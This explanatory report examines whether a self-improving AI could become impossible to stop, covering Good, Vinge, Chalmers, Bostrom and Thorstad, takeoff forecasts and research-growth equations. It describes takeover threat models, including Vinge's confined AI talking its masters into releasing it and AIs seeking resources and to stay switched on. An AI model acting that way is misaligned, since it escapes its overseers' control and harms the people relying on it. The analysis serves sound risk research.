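# Could a self-improving AI become impossible to stop? The argument, the objections, and the comparison with humans and animals

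## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

The intelligence explosion argument concerns what would happen once AI systems could do the work of the people who build them. Building AI is intellectual work, and a system that was good at it could help build a better system, which could help build a better one still, with each round perhaps taking less time than the last. If this went on long enough, machines would be as far beyond people as people are beyond gorillas, and people might no longer be able to stop them.

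The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. For decades afterwards it was discussed mostly outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books, but it has since become central to the field. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but they think an intelligence explosion is possible and want governments to prepare for one. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. "AI R&D" here means all the research and engineering that produces better AI, including ideas, code, experiments, training and testing.

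### How developers make and run an AI model

The systems in question are mostly large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. The weights start at random values, and the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Later, the network attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and programming jobs, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. A large training run can take three months or more, and developers only partly understand why the resulting weights work.

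Running a model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training it. A computer loads the model's file, takes in some text and calculates a reply piece by piece. The same file can run on thousands of chips at once, so one trained model can do the work of a large staff. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. For example, it writes code, runs it, reads the result and continues.

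"Self-improvement" is a slightly misleading term for what happens today. A model helps write the code and run the experiments for a successor, which developers must then train. It does not normally rewrite its own weights while it works. Recursive self-improvement is any process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones, with or without human involvement.

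All of this takes computing power, or compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the compute used to train a model, to run it, and to carry out research experiments. More chips provide more compute, but better software can also achieve more with the same amount. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. By one simple measure, the paper finds that the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

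A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion took place, "hard" and "soft" takeoff differ only in speed.

### The five steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs like this:

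1. AI systems come to do AI R&D as well as expert humans do it.
2. Better systems then produce better systems faster, and the gains do not fade.
3. The process runs far past human ability before it meets a limit.
4. Something that far ahead could override people, much as people override animals.
5. All this happens before people can notice it, agree on what to do, and act.

The argument also requires the system's aims to conflict with ours, a condition that people who state the argument often leave out. A machine might be able to override people but have no reason to. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Many later writers think conflict is the likely outcome even without malice, because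 having resources and staying switched on help with almost any aim.

The conclusion depends on every one of these steps. Arguments like this are weaker than they seem, because readers who accept each step tend to accept the whole. If AI never reaches expert level at AI R&D, human researchers will continue to set the pace. If it does reach that level but each improvement makes the next one harder to find, the process speeds up for a while and then dies down. If it levels off a little above the best human scientists, the resulting AIs would be very good scientists, but people could still outvote them, lock them out or unplug them. Step 4 can fail even if the machines are brilliant, because intelligence may bring much less power than the comparison with animals suggests. And if the whole process takes thirty years in plain view, people have that long to intervene.

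An example with invented odds illustrates how much weaker the whole argument is than any one step. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of being true and the steps are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who accepted these odds would think each step quite likely but the whole argument more likely wrong than right. Adding the conflict of aims as a sixth item at 80% lowers the figure to 26%.

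But the steps are not independent. Steps 2, 3 and 5 all depend on how strong the feedback is. With strong feedback, AI progresses a long way in a short time, which makes it more likely both that AI far surpasses people and that people react too late. If the feedback is weak, all three steps probably fail. Links like this raise the joint probability, which reaches 80% in the extreme case where the five steps either all happen or all fail. Other links lower it. For example, a startling success at step 1 might frighten governments into acting, and step 5 would then fail. If each step has a probability of 80% and we know nothing about the links, the joint probability could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It makes more sense to estimate how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply those figures.

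The product measures only one route to losing control of AI. People could also lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another to systems that improve at an ordinary pace. A sceptic who refutes step 2 has therefore refuted this argument but has not shown that AI is safe.

### From Turing to Good

In a 1951 radio talk, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Alan Turing asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. He allowed that they might keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but expected the species to feel greatly humbled even so. He was less reassuring in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, written at about the same time, where he thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He did not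 describe a loop in which machines design better machines.

The argument comes from I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be" an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind.

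Good's definition does not justify the word "unquestionably." It guarantees that the machine is better at design than people are, but not that later improvements will come as easily as earlier ones. His sentence therefore establishes steps 1 and 2 only if step 2 is already true. Cunningham and colleagues single out this sentence and object that no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other part of the feedback loop gets stuck.

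Good goes on to say that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is the control problem, and people who quote the passage tend to leave it out. It is also a strange condition, because people would be relying on the machine to tell them how to restrain it. Good opens his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not predicting doom.

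### Vinge and Yudkowsky: why people could not stop it

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but avoided its worst consequences. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) sets out steps 4 and 5 in full. Vinge argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people solve problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and people, and the change might come as a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He argued that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

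Vinge gave two reasons why people could not just prevent this. The first was that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. The second was that confinement would fail. He compared a confined AI to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes of the masters' time, and over years like that the prisoner could surely devise some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to their release. This assumes that the prisoner wants to get out and that the masters act on the advice. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what comes after the event. He also said the event might never happen, because hardware progress would flatten if people could not automate the increasingly complex design work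 behind it. This is an early version of the objection from bottlenecks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did more than anyone to spread the argument, treated it as a design problem. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that AI might improve far beyond the human level, and very quickly on human timescales. He concluded that no safety measure should depend on the AI having limited intelligence, believing something false, or being held by force. Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and perhaps with coining it. In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2007) described the loop as an AI rewriting its own cognitive functions and so getting better at rewriting them. This is a more literal kind of self-improvement than present-day models carry out.

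### Chalmers puts it in premises

The most careful older version of the argument comes from the philosopher of mind David Chalmers. In *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), he uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest, or active prevention.

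Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce it faster. He supports the second by observing that programs and learning methods can nearly always be improved. The third premise is Good's loop, which assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis.

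In his own example of how it could fail, the first gain is 10%, but it yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, which yields 2.5%, and so on. The total never gets more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow. If every generation gained a steady 10%, the forty-ninth would reach about 100 times the starting level. Machines design better machines in both cases, as Good described, but only the steady gains lead to an explosion.

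Chalmers also answers people who deny that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. He says the argument requires only some ability that grows along with the ability to build systems that have it (he suggests programming), and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science or making weapons. Whether the link exists is a separate question for each of those other abilities.

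His argument does not establish the speed that step 5 requires. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later stages. A process that takes decades would leave time for the defeaters he lists to take effect. He has shown how steps 1 to 3 could fit together, but his argument leaves open whether anyone could stop the process.

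### Bostrom, and the turn to aims

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, did the most to develop the rest of the argument. His paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) predicted explosive progress in every scientific and technological field once superintelligence existed. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he asked how fast a takeoff might be and whether the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He also argued at length that high intelligence can go with almost any final aim, which is the neglected condition about conflict. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), a short article in a philosophy magazine, adds another reason to expect a sudden takeoff. If the software for general intelligence proves much harder to find than the hardware, a large stock of cheap computing power will already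 be available to run it when somebody finds it.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares focus mainly on the aims an AI would have. They argue that developers train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so the systems end up with preferences that nobody chose. They conclude that a superintelligence made by anything like present methods would kill everyone.

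The older writers tended to predict dates that were too early. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended. Yudkowsky forecast in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021, and later marked the article obsolete. Chalmers, if anything, erred towards caution, and said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. None of the argument's five steps contains a date, so a missed forecast does not refute any of them, but it is a reason to distrust anybody's confidence about timing.

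### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

Two of the most thorough treatments from 2026 define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues use it to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

The second meaning rests on a sum. Chalmers quotes an early version from Yudkowsky, which assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once AI systems do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so after four years there would have been infinitely many doublings. As Chalmers immediately points out, physics rules this out, and the infinity is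 best read as a sign that the model has stopped applying.

If five years of AI progress arrived in six months and then progress stopped, Chan and colleagues would call it an explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues would not. Cunningham and colleagues also use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or compute. This is the more useful of the two ideas for measurement, and such acceleration can also last for a while and then end.

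This report uses "intelligence explosion" in the first sense, years of progress in months or less, and calls the infinite version "growth to infinity". Step 5 requires only that progress be faster than people can respond to, and a finite burst could be enough. Refuting growth to infinity therefore doesn't refute the argument, though critics sometimes think it does.

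## How would AI systems speed up their own development, and how quickly?

One round of the loop starts with a model that works as a researcher inside an AI company. Suppose the company wants a successor that learns more from the same compute. Copies of the current model read the records of earlier experiments and propose a few hundred changes to the training procedure. They write the code for each change and try it on small models that take little compute to train. Most of the changes do nothing. The copies combine the ones that helped, test them on larger models, and give a final training procedure to the people in charge, who start the big training run. During the run, the copies watch for faults and write practice tasks for the new model. They then test the successor, and the company gives it the job the copies had been doing.

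*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) suggested that future systems might handle this entire cycle on their own, though systems at the time struggled with long or poorly defined tasks. Today's systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, but people still have to step in.

The successor may be better at research, so that it picks more promising experiments, or it may need less compute, so that the same chips can run more copies. If it needs half the compute for the same work, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI does all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand this workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Their evidence is the price of running a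 model of a given ability, which has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability. At those rates, a hundredfold gain takes between eight months and two years. Some of the fall in price came from better chips, however, so software improvements alone would take longer.

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without setting off runaway improvement. Chan and colleagues think self-improving AI would differ in how much of the work the machine does. Suppose every task in a research project is necessary. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only twice as fast. If AI did 90% of it, the project would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the speedup would come when AI took over the last few tasks that still needed people.

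### One program, one company or a whole economy

Yudkowsky's early writings describe a "seed AI", a program built to understand and rewrite its own source code. Each edit takes a moment, and the improved program can immediately make the next one. The process could run on one computer and finish within hours, before anyone outside the room knew it had started.

Neural networks don't fit the seed AI picture well, because most improvements require months of training in a building full of chips. A very capable system might find a way to edit its weights directly, or to learn without long training runs, but it would have to be very capable already, so this possibility doesn't explain how the process starts.

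Chan and colleagues imagine an automated workforce inside a company. Many copies of an AI share tools and code, and no single copy has to understand the whole system. Outsiders might see new models arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, or they might see very little, because companies use their best systems internally first.

The economist Robin Hanson expects improvement to spread across the whole economy. Many firms would each get better at some part of AI, and they would buy, copy and steal one another's advances. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected a single project to get far ahead of everyone else in weeks or hours. Hanson expected fast change too. He had written that year that growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and that after another such jump the world economy might double in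 a week to a month. They disagreed mainly about whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind.

Hanson thought that a capable mind consists of a great many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, and that no single team could assemble them faster than everyone else combined. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The tools were excellent, but the team never improved faster than the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky answered that this feedback loop was weak because the team's brains stayed the same, whereas an AI would improve the intelligence it used to make improvements. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one other on average and grows rapidly if it releases slightly more.

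Each of them has been partly right so far. One general learning procedure, applied to an enormous body of text, has produced abilities that Hanson expected engineers to collect piece by piece. But no project has left the others behind. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a gap of about four months between the best Chinese models and the leaders. That figure uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general ability that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and the forecasters suspect that the true gap is larger. Four months is a small lead at today's pace, but at ten times the pace it would contain more than three years of progress at the current rate. A company that accelerated first could therefore pull far ahead of close rivals unless they copied its methods quickly.

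### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can also improve the hardware it runs on. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that each chip does more. In the chip production loop, robots increase the supply of chips by building and running the factories and mining the raw materials.

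The software loop has the shortest delay, about three months for a large training run and much less for fine-tuning an existing model. A new chip design can go into production within weeks. If the yearly doubling of Nvidia's AI chip revenue is a fair guide, factories would then need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. A new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, partly because of the short delay. Software research also happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it. They also know their own procedures better than anyone else's. Chip researchers work at other companies, and much of their knowledge passes from master to apprentice rather than through files an AI could learn from. Their experiments also need physical equipment. Chip production comes last because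 it involves all kinds of physical work, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. The software loop could well start first but still be too weak to cause such an explosion. Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios fairly plausible. They describe these in terms of effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. They count a thousandfold increase as roughly equal to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

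- In the gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves. Progress begins at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after robots are building factories.
- In the bumpy scenario, software races ahead by about one GPT-sized jump and then slows down. Chips and factories take over later.
- In the rapid scenario, software advances by at least two such jumps within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the hardware loops before progress has noticeably slowed.

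In the gradual scenario, people would see mines, power stations and chip factories being built in many countries. In the rapid scenario, most of the early change would happen inside existing data centres, most of which are in the United States.

Davidson and colleagues also ask how fast the loops could ever run. Effective compute has lately grown about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold increase takes three years. If it doubled every day, the same increase would take ten days, about a hundred times faster. They think this is conceivable, partly because fruit flies, whose brains are small biological computers, can double their numbers in about a day. The comparison is shaky, as they partly concede, because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software.

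### How many researchers would the AI be worth?

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce by dividing the amount of text that a company's chips can produce by the amount that a day's research takes. They measure text in tokens, the fragments, usually a little shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. OpenAI alone has enough chips for running models to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI R&D tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. The division gives

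10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. They allow for a day's work taking ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so their range runs from 2 × 10⁶ to 2 × 10⁸.

The estimate depends on some generous assumptions. Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems do. If it cost a hundred times as much, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000. They also assume that every chip that runs models would be used for research, with none left for paying customers. Finally, they count eight hours of a model's output as a day of expert work, although the models on the benchmark did not yet perform at expert level.

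Other methods give very different numbers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), whose approach Chan and colleagues follow, gives a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million, and counts only work that AI can already do. If a human thinks at about 380 words a minute, a working day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI's chips could match the output of 80 million people. Dividing the company's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000. Even that is ten times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts at all the frontier companies. So if expert-level AI arrives at today's running costs, the automated workforce will probably be much larger than the human one. At the lowest estimate of 100,000, though, a company that kept 90% of its capacity for customers would gain only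 about 10,000 researchers.

Twenty million automated researchers would not do AI research thousands of times faster than a few thousand people do. They would duplicate one another's work, and copies of one model may be especially likely to have the same ideas. Some steps can't begin until others finish. The researchers would also have to share the chips on which experiments run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with some 56% of them available for training and experiments. If 20 million researchers shared those, there would be about 32 researchers per chip.

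However, a headcount may understate the value of better AI, because many mediocre researchers may never find what one brilliant researcher would. Chan and colleagues argue that we should expect large gains because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if the companies had a tenth as many researchers. That seems right, but it doesn't show that having ten times as many would speed up progress by as much, since companies would prioritize their most valuable projects and the extra researchers would work on less valuable ones.

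### How fast, and what would people see?

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by length. As AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, summarises his terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In a slow takeoff, people could pass laws, see how they worked and change them. In a moderate one, new models would arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, and governments would have to rely mostly on existing powers and plans. A fast takeoff could be over before a group that meets weekly had a chance to discuss it.

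Davidson and colleagues now consider a fast takeoff very unlikely, because chips are limited and training takes months. They add that language models are arguably already at human level by the standards of the older discussion, and superintelligence has not followed. This second point is weaker, because a model that writes and programs as well as a person but cannot run a research project cannot yet improve AI on its own.

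If they are right, nearly every serious forecast falls into Bostrom's moderate class, which is too broad to be much use. Two months and nine years both count as moderate, but governments could do far more to respond in nine years.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed calling an AI takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought AI systems somewhat less capable than transformative AI would already be extremely useful and would change the economy first.

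Economic output can be a misleading measure of takeoff speed, however. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a short post on the definition, points out that AI could improve gradually and have little effect on the economy until it was almost transformative. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and that part quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. The world economy then grows by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. Because it more than doubles in the fourth year alone, before any four-year doubling is complete, Christiano's definition makes this a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout. Output can also fail to show the danger, since Yudkowsky has said that he expects fairly ordinary growth right up to the moment when AI kills everyone.

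More recent forecasts measure AI progress directly. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, gives the best-known estimate for software alone. It gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. Making that much progress in a year would be startling, but it might not produce a superintelligence. In a comment on the work, one of the two conceded that he was far less sure how much software could improve than their simulations implied, and that they should have given more weight to very dramatic outcomes.

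Chan and colleagues calculate how soon progress could reach ten times its present pace if AI did all the research. They start from an estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. On the central estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, each further doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, and by that time a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. The next doubling would take 12 days, but a large training run now takes three months. Chan and colleagues set this conflict aside in their calculation.

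The AI Futures Project starts its count earlier, at an "automated coder" that could replace a leading company's entire programming staff. The count ends at superintelligence, defined as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all intellectual work. In simulations with the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), using settings chosen by the forecaster Eli Lifland, going from automated coder to superintelligence took less than a year in 26% of cases and less than three years in 43%. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which left a 40% chance that it would take more than three years or never happen. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on when it would start.

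The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* predicts a somewhat slower takeoff than before because it includes the time it takes to retrain a model with new algorithms, which earlier forecasts left out. Retraining is one of the most obvious delays in the loop, and its absence from such a detailed model suggests that other delays may be missing too. To allow for this, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, assumed in a quarter of his simulations that the step from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything would take at least six months. All of the group's forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a government order to slow down would make takeoff longer than they predict.

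## Would progress speed up or run into diminishing returns?

Every forecast of a fast takeoff assumes that automated researchers will keep finding improvements quickly. The main objection from economics is that discoveries get harder as a field matures, because researchers make the easy ones first. If the same is true of AI research, progress might only keep its old pace, or might even slow down, as the automated workforce grows.

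*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the amount of research with its results across a range of industries, products and firms. In all of them, research effort was rising substantially while progress per researcher was falling sharply. The leading example is Moore's Law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. The chip industry kept up this pace for decades, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

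*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives similar figures for medicine and farming. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields dropped by 15%.

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion accept all this. Cunningham and colleagues point out that studies of software and AI algorithms find the same pattern, so a fixed number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress. The disagreement is about whether an automated workforce would grow fast enough to offset this slowdown.

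### Thorstad's argument

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to suppose that AI will approach human intelligence. But he doubts that a long period of accelerating growth will follow and end with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks that this extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom have not provided it.

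Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are shrewder and live deeper, so a catch that once took minutes takes days or weeks. He partly agrees that AI will be better at research, because human research slows down partly as people struggle to master an ever larger stock of knowledge, and machines are very good at that. But he thinks the main difficulty is that any sensible researcher will make the easy discoveries first, leaving only harder ones. Even a small decline in productivity then becomes a large one after many rounds of self-improvement.

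He also warns against extending a curve too far. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the proportionality thesis, Chalmers's link between intelligence and design ability. Chalmers supported it by comparing Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the first days of computing, when nearly all the easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such systems, so intelligence and design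 ability are different things. Both replies seem right. At most, the example shows that returns were high at one moment, and the argument works only if they stay high.

A weaker reason Thorstad gives is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. But whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means expected odds of about ten to one. If a program's Elo rises steadily, its expected odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially.

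Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially. Researchers have since come to rely on one, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Chan and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. But developers were also using far more compute each year, so this trend doesn't show that software improvements alone could sustain such growth.

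*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical criticism of this kind, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. This is a fair point against critics who target only the most extreme version, since people might lose control of AI long before it became several orders of magnitude more intelligent than them.

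Thorstad is right that growing difficulty compounds over many rounds. But the automated workforce compounds too, and his fishing comparison leaves this out, because the number of fishermen in his pond never depends on the catch.

### The growth equation

To compare the two effects, economists use an equation based on work by the growth theorist Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, for example how efficiently it uses compute, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are. Bostrom had put much the same idea into words in *Superintelligence*, where the rate at which intelligence grows equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement.

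The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they improve it only about 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

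(1/A) · dA/dt = A^(−β) · E^λ

The left side is now the growth rate, the proportion by which software improves in a given time. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 0, ideas get no harder to find and the growth rate stays the same. If β is 1, every doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

To keep the growth rate steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort (E) then leads to λ/β doublings of software quality (A). This ratio, r, is called the returns to research effort. If r is 2, doubling research effort eventually makes the software four times as good.

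Cunningham and colleagues show how to estimate r from the past. Where a technology has improved at a constant rate, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Under Moore's Law, chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times. Research effort grew 18-fold over the same period, which is about four doublings. So each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of density, and r was about 5.

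The most famous example of ideas getting harder to find therefore has an r far above 1. Under this equation, Moore's Law would have sped up if better chips had brought a proportionate increase in the number of chip researchers. However, Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, and r would be lower if only the number of researchers had grown. AI software may also behave differently from chips. Still, falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, and to show that an explosion would die out, a critic has to show that β is larger than λ.

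### What full automation changes

While people do the research, E can grow only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If an improvement halves the compute needed to run a model, twice as many copies can run, so doubling A doubles E.

An improvement might instead halve the compute needed to train a model. The company could then train a more capable model on the same chips, which would give it better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this also doubles the effective number of researchers, though they admit that the assumption is questionable. In either case E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

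dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ,

and dividing by A gives a growth rate of c · A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of software quality now makes further improvement 2^β times harder and the workforce 2^λ times faster. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises with every doubling. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the doublings arrive at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

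Chan and colleagues' 17-month estimate uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These are averages of the central estimates that Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made for three branches of AI research. The difference, λ − β, is 0.39, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For growth to become ten times as fast, software quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all nine take

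4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

With other values of λ and β, the same start leads to very different results. If λ is 0.7 and β is 1, for example, the difference is −0.3, r is 0.7, and each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. The table shows how many months a given number of doublings takes.

| Doublings | Speeding up (λ − β = 0.39) | Steady (λ − β = 0) | Fading (λ − β = −0.3) |
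|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 22.5 | 35.6 |
| 7 | 16.1 | 31.5 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 107.0 |

After 17 months, software is about 500 times as good as at the start in the accelerating case and eight times as good in the fading case. Progress in the fading case never stops completely, but it takes almost nine years to reach the same 500-fold improvement (nine doublings), and by then the growth rate is less than a sixth of what it was at the start.

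The accelerating case can't continue for long as described. The intervals shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them would add up to only 19 months. The equation again implies infinite growth in a finite time, so some limit that it leaves out would have to take effect first.

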